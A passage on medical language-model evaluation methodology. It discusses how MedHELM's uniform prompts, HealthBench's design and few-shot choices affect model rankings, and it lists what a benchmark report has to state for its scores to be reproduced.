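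In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) used MedHELM, a medical version of HELM, to compare nine models on 37 benchmarks that cover diagnosis, clinical notes, messages to patients, research and administration. For each benchmark, they gave every model the same prompt, written for that task, citing fairness and scalability as the reasons.

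The scalability argument is strong because one run of the whole suite costs between $805 and $1,850 per model, and a search over 110 prompts would multiply much of that. For a cheap model, most of the cost is grading. In the earlier preprint of *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), running Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmarks cost about $43, while having three other models grade its free-text answers cost about $772.

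The fairness argument is weaker because MedHELM's ranking includes a lead that depends on the prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, MedHELM's scores are 0.34 for o3-mini and 0.21 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as Aali and colleagues' baseline. That 13-point lead disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning.

MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, came first with 66%, and the two Claude models followed with 63%. With 37 benchmarks and eight rivals, each model has 296 comparisons, so the three-point gap is about nine comparisons. Bedi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models performed best, but some of that advantage may come from prompts that didn't ask the other models to reason. This problem should shrink as more leading models reason by default.

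HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has models reply to 5,000 free-text health conversations. Graders score the replies against criteria written by physicians. Bedi and colleagues compare its setting to an advice line for patients. Solved examples would be out of place in such a test, because patients don't supply sample answers when they ask a question.

Examples are also hard to fit in the prompt when the input is a long patient record. Jeong and colleagues had to leave two groups of clinical-note questions out of their three-shot tests because a single note filled the context windows of most of the older models they tested.

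Company reports are harder to compare with these benchmarks because they may use hand-tuned prompts, as Google did for MedGemma. Such prompts are a fair way to show what a model can do, but the scores shouldn't be compared directly with scores from untuned prompts.

Some studies from 2026 report both zero-shot and few-shot results, including Machcha and colleagues' work on abstaining and Jiang and colleagues' test of GPT-5 on trial reports. This is more useful than either score alone, because readers can see whether a conclusion holds with both kinds of prompt.

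### What a report has to state

Jeong and colleagues tried to recreate the original tests of seven families of medical models, including the two for images, but many details were missing. Only BioMistral's developers had published the full prompt format for multiple-choice questions. Five of the original evaluations had used few-shot prompts, but the team could recover the examples only for Meditron. Even for Meditron, the format in the paper applied only to the fine-tuned versions, and the team couldn't reliably reproduce the prompted scores with the format in the published code.

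For someone else to reproduce a score, a report needs to give:

- the exact version of the model, such as "o3-mini-2025-01-31", and any setting that controls how long it reasons
- the complete prompt as the model received it, including any system message (the standing instructions before the user's text), headers and punctuation
- the demonstrations and their order, or the pool, selection method and random seed that produced them
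- the temperature, the limit on the length of a reply, and the number of runs
- the rule for finding the answer in a reply, and the number of replies in which it found none
- the version of the test set, including the number of options and the questions left out
- the number of prompts tried, and the labelled data used to choose between them

Researchers should also publish the model's raw reply to every question, where patient privacy allows it. Others can then use the replies to run a paired test, apply a different scoring rule, or check whether the model favoured one option letter. They can do this even after the company has withdrawn the model and nobody can repeat the original run.
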